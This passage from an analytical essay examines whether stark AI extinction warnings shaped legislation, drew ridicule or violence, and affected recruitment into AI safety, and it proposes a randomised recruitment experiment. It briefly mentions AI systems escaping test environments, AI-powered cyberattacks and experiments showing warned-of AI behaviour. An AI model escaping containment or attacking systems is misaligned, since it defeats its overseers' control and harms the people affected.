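The timing suggests that the bill had other causes. Sanders and Casar called for the ban nearly a year after the book appeared but soon after a string of AI-powered cyberattacks (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026, *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*). In his statement that day, Sanders described almost daily stories of companies losing control of their technology. Coxon's post came six days later, so it cannot have prompted the announcement, though it may have won the bill more attention and supporters.

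Soares thought the Hugging Face attack had helped, and he took some hope from it because the public could see parts of his argument borne out with no known permanent damage. The book may have helped its readers interpret the incident, which may in turn have made the book easier to believe for people who had seen the attack. Sales figures and endorsement counts would not measure either effect.

The link between Soares and Coxon is clearer, but it does not show that the book persuaded Coxon to leave. Coxon contacted Soares a day or two before resigning. Soares suggested that Coxon organise his colleagues instead, and later said, "I'm super glad that he ignored my advice." The resignation then drew attention to Soares, and within a week the news site Zeteo had published his essay *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026), one of a pair on whether to believe the new warnings.

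Coxon's success is hard to attribute to what he said. In May 2024 Jan Leike had left OpenAI with a similar complaint about safety, and about 6.1 million people viewed his post. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic with the warning that "the world is in peril" and reached about 1 million people in two days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) offers two explanations for the difference. One is that by September Americans were already angry about data centres and their possible effect on electricity bills. The other is an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a belief, true or false, comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it.

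Coxon also wrote that AI "could" kill everyone, not that it certainly would, and he named the companies he held responsible. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade, far below Soares's estimate. The year's most widely read AI warning thus raised alarm and gave readers an obvious target for their anger, much as Sandman and Valenti had recommended to antinuclear campaigners. But the wording may have had little to do with how widely it was read, because an insider's resignation is more newsworthy than a book by two long-standing critics.

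Worry about jobs gave politicians another reason to act. Before the bill, Sanders and Casar were known for warning about mass unemployment and the power of technology companies, and Casar had urged Democrats to become "AI populists". In the Associated Press poll, about as many Americans wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under control. Soares, by contrast, told his interviewer that he was "not really an AI job apocalypse guy".

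The bill offers evidence for both sides of the argument about candour. Its sponsors came to the issue of superintelligence through concerns about jobs and data centres, which suggests that everyday harms can lead politicians towards the larger danger. But they also named the disempowerment of humanity in the bill, as Soares had urged, and most voters apparently did not find that ridiculous.

People who are very concerned can also feel helpless. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who answered the Associated Press poll, was afraid of losing his job to self-driving trucks and brought up the *Terminator* films, in which machines turn on humanity. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. A poll that measures worry doesn't show whether someone like him would ever write to his senator.

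### Ridicule, campaigns against "doomers" and the attack on Altman's home

Some critics think that extreme forecasts damage the credibility of everyone who worries about AI. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, noted that Yudkowsky had once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but added that a person can be overconfident, inconsistent and "a serial doom-monger, and still be right". C. P. Snow seems to have suffered no penalty for his failed forecast of a nuclear explosion, but Yudkowsky is still campaigning, and reviewers can look up what he said.

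Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objected instead that nothing could prove the book's story wrong. Anyone who forecasts extinction faces this difficulty, since nobody would survive to confirm a correct forecast. Forecasters who give conditional warnings may also look foolish if governments act on the warnings and prevent the disaster. The 510,000 deaths projected in Imperial College's Report 9 were a warning of this kind. Forecasters can reduce the problem by predicting smaller, earlier events, such as AI systems escaping from test environments.

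MIRI's reputation for oddness is part of its appeal to some sympathisers. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* says that when the reviewer once asked MIRI's staff why a donor should fund them over better-connected groups, they answered "moral clarity". The reviewer felt uncertain and confused, as did most people in AI safety by that account. Certainty may help a small group stand out, but it also makes the group easier to caricature. Coxon attracted mockery too, despite his years inside the industry. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job".

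Industry groups now use the word "doomer" in political attacks. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections, accuse AI safety campaigners of holding back the country's progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. The super PACs' backers include Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's hostility to AI.

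Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, rejected the charge that campaigners were trying to help AI companies. He worried instead that many in the movement were too close to the companies to propose anything that would really hurt them. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit concerned with fairness in AI, thought money on both sides had polarised the field and drawn policymakers away from civil rights. Hoes and Gilardi found no such distraction among people who read headlines, but their experiments could not show whether legislators are distracted.

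Companies that stand to lose money from regulation would probably have opposed it whatever the campaigners said. Predictions of extinction may have given them a convenient label, but a campaign about jobs or data centres would have threatened the same profits.

In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Industry figures, including Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". The Inquirer reported that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

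Those posts show at most that whoever wrote them knew about the book, not that the book caused the attack. A person already inclined to violence may go looking for frightening ideas, and the book's many other readers did not attack anyone. A single case cannot show whether warnings of extinction make violence slightly more likely.

Yudkowsky had foreseen the worry and argued against desperate acts in his 2022 post. Soares wants governments to do the enforcing. In the October interview he compared the danger to Iran's uranium enrichment programme, which the United States has bombed, and said he could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if they had a real chance of producing a superintelligence. "That is just how a nation treats a serious problem," he said. He clearly distinguishes force by a state from violence by an individual, but critics of the rhetoric doubt that every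 frightened listener will observe the distinction.

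## Whether declarations of doom attract or deter young researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares now direct their warnings mostly at governments, but students choosing a career hear them too. A declaration of doom could deter these students, because training as a researcher takes years and seems pointless if the research will fail or come too late. It could also attract people who want to work where the stakes are highest. The same message could easily deter some students and attract others, and counting only those who join the field would miss the ones it deterred.

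### The people surveys miss

Suppose 50 students at a university would go into AI safety if nobody told them it was hopeless. A well-known researcher then gives a bleak talk, which attracts 10 students who would not otherwise have joined and puts off 25 of the 50. The field gains 35 people instead of 50. In a later survey of those 35, 10 (29 per cent) would credit the talk with recruiting them, but the survey would miss the 25 students it put off. Accounts from activists who credited Helen Caldicott's speeches likewise leave out anyone the speeches may have put off.

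Real surveys are even more selective. In 2020 the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) surveyed about 200 people by invitation, most of them already involved or interested in its kind of work. In 2025, 123 former participants in MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, chose to answer its survey, and MATS (2026) warns that engaged and successful participants were overrepresented. Neither survey could have reached a student who read a gloomy post and chose another field.

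### How fast the field is growing

About 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. These rough counts leave out many university researchers. Policy, advocacy and other non-technical work grew faster (from about 100 people to 500) than technical research (from about 300 to 600).

Applications to training programmes have grown faster than jobs. Kairos (2026), a non-profit that runs several such programmes, reports receiving 6,000 applications for one round of SPAR, its research mentorship scheme, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Many of the extra applications were weak, but the number of strong ones also rose.

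| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at AI safety organisations | About 400 (2022) | About 1,100 (2025) |
| Applications to SPAR | 2,400 | 6,000 (2026, six months later) |
| Share of applicants accepted by MATS | 33% (summer 2022) | About 5% (summer 2026) |
| AI safety's share of papers at three leading machine-learning conferences | 1.0% (2022) | 8.3% (2026, two of the three conferences) |

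Most of this growth came after Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post of April 2022, so declarations of doom have not stopped the field from growing. But ChatGPT was released that November, and interest in all kinds of AI has risen sharply since. The field might have grown more, or less, if Yudkowsky had said nothing.

Kairos reports that many applicants said recent events prompted their interest, including Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, and the attack on Hugging Face. Such events make the danger believable without suggesting that nothing can be done about it, so they resemble alarm messages more than despair messages.

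Kairos now estimates that its most promising recruits need five to nine months to start doing useful work, down from one to three years, which it had worried would be too slow if advanced AI arrived soon. It attributes this mainly to people feeling more urgency and being more willing to leave university or a well-paid job. The shorter estimate weakens one argument for deterrence, because a student who expects disaster in five years has little reason to start a long doctorate but may still think nine months of preparation worthwhile. However, the estimate covers only the strongest participants, and Kairos had reason to sound optimistic because it published the figure while announcing a $50 million grant and ten job openings.

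### What people say drew them in

Asya, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, describes a larger survey by the funder in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. In 2023 the funder asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group and 20 per cent named the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Yudkowsky's writing came fourth, at 11 per cent, just behind a series of conferences. The next most frequently named author was the philosopher Will MacAskill, at 5 per cent.

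This shows that Yudkowsky has recruited many people, but not that they joined because of his despair. The category covers about two decades of his writing, including essays on how to reason well and a popular Harry Potter story. Ryan Kidd, who now helps run MATS, read both at school but did not expect human-level AI soon until about 2020, after encountering the idea again through other people. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, had the impression that many MATS participants "come out of the Eliezer discourse", which is also too broad to separate the effect of Yudkowsky's despair from that of his other writing.

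The histories Asya collected suggest that a warning is often only the first step into the field. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the testing organisation Apollo Research, received *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, in his first week at university in 2015. A Harvard student called Gabe received a copy of *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, and joined a small group that met weekly in a dining hall to discuss extinction. Both books are alarming but hold that people can reduce the danger. Asya speculates that people often follow the subject online in a fairly detached way until an in-person event leads them to take a career change seriously. Meeting researchers their own age may also strengthen students' sense of efficacy by showing them that an ordinary student can do the work.

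Asya asked all these people because they are doing work Asya admires. Coefficient Giving also funds many of the groups and programmes that respondents named, and it ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants.

John Sherman is the clearest case of a stark warning recruiting someone. He worked in television for decades and says he knew nothing about AI until a couple of years ago. He then came across Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME, which forecast that everyone would die if somebody built a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions. Sherman now runs two organisations that warn the public about extinction. But he is a campaigner rather than a young researcher, and the article's warning was conditional. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he describes the task of motivating people as "persuading people that they can make a difference".

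*New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* reports interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to move into the field from careers such as law, government and technology. Their motives included fear of a catastrophe, a wish to use their experience on something important, and a sense of responsibility heightened by parenthood. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs. But five interviewees pointed to recent upheavals in government, charities and large technology companies, which had put experienced people back on the job market. Warnings about AI may more easily persuade people to change careers if they have just been made redundant than if they are happily employed.

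### What machine-learning researchers wanted to read

Warnings may work differently on people who already have the technical skills. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory texts on AI risk to 28 researchers, chosen at random from people with papers at three leading conferences in 2021. The researchers preferred technical texts aimed at people like themselves, and they liked a piece by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt best. They commonly complained about philosophical approaches, speculation, and a focus on existential risk or fear. They wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence.

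Gates and Burns called this a small pilot, and it measured whether researchers liked and agreed with the texts, not whether they changed what they worked on. The technical texts also differed from the others in several ways, so a reader who disliked a long philosophical essay about extinction might have objected to the extinction, the philosophy or the length. A text that avoids mentioning extinction could also attract researchers to problems that have little to do with extinction.

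The study is also old for this field. In 2022 few AI systems could do anything like what these texts warned about. As a reader of the Transformer article pointed out, researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research have since demonstrated some of this behaviour in experiments, so today's warnings can include more of the evidence the 28 researchers asked for. The growth in conference papers is consistent with that. Most of it came from people with no visible link to the dedicated safety organisations or their funders. They may have joined because there were now experiments to run, though the overall growth of AI research must also have contributed.

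### Students who left university

The press has paid much attention to students who drop out because they fear AI. The best-known is Alice Blair, who enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI," she told Forbes, according to Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) Although Blair expected extinction in a large majority of scenarios, she joined the field as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, where she hoped to meet other people who wanted to make AI safe.

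An elmerdata.ai blog post in *No Fate But What We Make* describes a "dropout wave" at Harvard and MIT but names only one other student, Adam Kaufman, who left Harvard to work at Redwood Research. Asya's article describes an Adam who is almost certainly the same person, and fear plays a smaller part in that account. He joined a reading group at Harvard, made most of his close friends there and grew more worried as language models improved. He then did a MATS fellowship at Redwood and enjoyed it so much that he took time off from his degree to stay.

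The press describes these two named students as leaving university because of AGI, but for one of them friendship and interesting work seem to have mattered at least as much. Others in Asya's article took a semester off for an internship or to study AI safety. Kairos says that more people are leaving university for such work, but gives no number. Leaving university is also unusual enough to attract reporters, who are unlikely to write about a student who reads the same forecast and stays on a different course.

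Evidence that warnings deter people is thinner still. *Exaggerated fear of AI is causing real harm*, an essay published by Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, reports that an unspecified number of high school students taking courses from an AI education firm were apprehensive because they had heard that AI might lead to human extinction and did not want to be part of that. These students objected to building AI on moral grounds rather than believing that nothing could be done, so they might have been willing to work on making it safe. People who think AI is advancing too fast may even see the loss of a few future engineers as an advantage.

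### Outsiders who do not share the gloom

The Transformer article, published in spring 2026, argues that the AI safety movement keeps outsiders away by talking mainly to itself. A protest its writer watched outside Anthropic's office that March drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Women are more than twice as concerned about AI as men, according to a report the article cites, but few women work in the field, and the article suggests this is partly because the field gives low priority to present-day harms. Insiders have made similar complaints. According to Transformer, the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) mainly criticized the community's overly theoretical arguments and its insularity.

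One reader blamed the gloom in a comment on the article, writing that newcomers who don't accept "the doom thinking" are "made to feel crazy or ostracized" once they join an organisation. Others agreed, and one described outsiders who take courses, volunteer and finally get hired, only to find the culture hostile to them. Another reader on Transformer defended the focus on extinction, arguing that the article had confused AI safety with the much wider subject of AI governance, and that it makes little sense to put "the most impacted" first when extinction would affect everyone.

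The complaint is about conformity, which is slightly different from despair. A newcomer who puts the risk at 10 per cent may feel out of place among colleagues who put it at 90, even if they all think their work is useful. If people with lower estimates tend to leave, surveys of those who remain will find more pessimism than there was among the people the field originally attracted. But a handful of anonymous comments cannot show how many have left for this reason.

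Hiring practices may exclude some outsiders whether or not declarations of doom deter them. In interviews for *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next*, five people involved in hiring described questions about values that actually tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended. An experienced lawyer could fail such a test regardless of her views on extinction.

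### Pay, places and rejection

Pay is another possible explanation for the rise in applications. MATS pays its fellows $5,000 a month and covers housing, meals and travel. In 2026 it also began running three fellowships a year. Kairos advertised general roles at $105,000 to $145,000, with higher pay in San Francisco. Some applicants may also want a way into AI companies. One commenter on Kairos's announcement worried that programmes like these would train people who go on to make AI more capable, because those jobs pay so well.

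Rejection is at least as plausible a reason as despair for people to give up on the field. According to MATS, about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 fellowship and about 120 received offers. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, written by someone who has been rejected several times, says that rejections can lead people to drop out of AI safety entirely. It also reports that, among letters collected from more than 20 organisations, a few offered almost no feedback or advice.

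The shortage of places also means that deterring applicants would not necessarily reduce the number of new researchers. If a bleak message put off a third of MATS's applicants, nearly 1,500 would still compete for the same 120 places. The message would matter only by changing who applied. MATS found that the information in an application explains at most about a quarter of the variation in how mentors later rate fellows. Selectors therefore cannot reliably pick out the best remaining applicants, and losing strong ones would lower the quality of a cohort even if every place was filled. Deterrence would do more damage in roles that organisations struggle to fill. Kairos thinks the largest gap is now in generalists, who start and run projects, rather than researchers.

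### Climate science

Climate science should be a good place to study how grave warnings affect recruitment, because its scientists have issued them for decades, but the surveys that have attracted most attention were not designed to measure this. The Guardian's 2024 survey of IPCC authors reached only people who had stayed in the field long enough to become senior. Caroline Hickman's survey of young people did not track what they went on to study. A survey of doctoral students in climate science would find people under strain, but it would miss graduates who had chosen engineering or law instead.

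Despair may deter fewer people from climate science than from AI safety, because a young researcher who thinks governments will miss their climate targets can still do useful work on flood defences or crops, while someone who expects AI to kill everyone has no such fallback. A warning that helps one field recruit may also take people from another, since people who are moved by the size of a danger can switch fields. Ryan Kidd, for example, went from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter and then, after reading *The Precipice*, to AI risk.

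Job prospects could also explain any fall in the number of American students applying for doctorates in climate science. In February 2025 the US government dismissed hundreds of staff at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, one of the country's main employers of climate scientists. Students may be put off by doubts about finding paid work rather than by declarations of doom.

### Randomising an invitation

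No published study appears to have isolated the effect of despair messages on entry to AI safety, climate science or any similar field. A training programme could run one fairly cheaply by varying its own invitations. Suppose it emails computer science students at many universities. Every email would give the same dates, pay and description of the work, but the opening paragraph would differ at random:

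- Some students would read only about the technical problems.
- Some would read that AI could cause human extinction and that research can reduce the danger.
- Some would read that extinction is nearly certain and that research will probably not prevent it, in the words of a named researcher who believes this.

The programme would know everyone it had invited, so it could count the people who were put off as well as those who applied. An invitation implies that the work is worth doing, so even the bleakest version would be milder than a flat statement that nothing will help. That version would be much like Yudkowsky's 2022 post, which also urged people to keep working.

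The main obstacle is sample size. If 1 per cent of students normally apply, the programme would need about 4,700 in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect of a message that halved applications, and about 22,000 for one that cut them by a quarter. Friends in different groups may also compare emails. Sending the same version to everyone at a university would reduce that problem but require still more students.

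A smaller trial could vary the message on the first page of the application form. If 60 per cent of people who start the form normally finish it, a programme with 6,000 starters could detect a difference of about 4 percentage points in completion rates between two messages. But these people have already decided to apply, and the students most likely to despair may have gone elsewhere.

A bleak message might attract fewer but better applicants, or the reverse, so reviewers should score the applications without knowing which version each applicant read. The programme should then record who accepts a place, who finishes, and who is still in the field two years later. A message that attracts people through fear might bring in many recruits who later leave because of burnout, as the resident at Constellation did.

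Programme managers may not want to risk losing good applicants for an experiment. They could send everyone the same hopeful reminder a week before the deadline and compare applications from each group before and after it. If the students who first read the bleak version caught up with the others, the despair would have been brief and easy to reverse.
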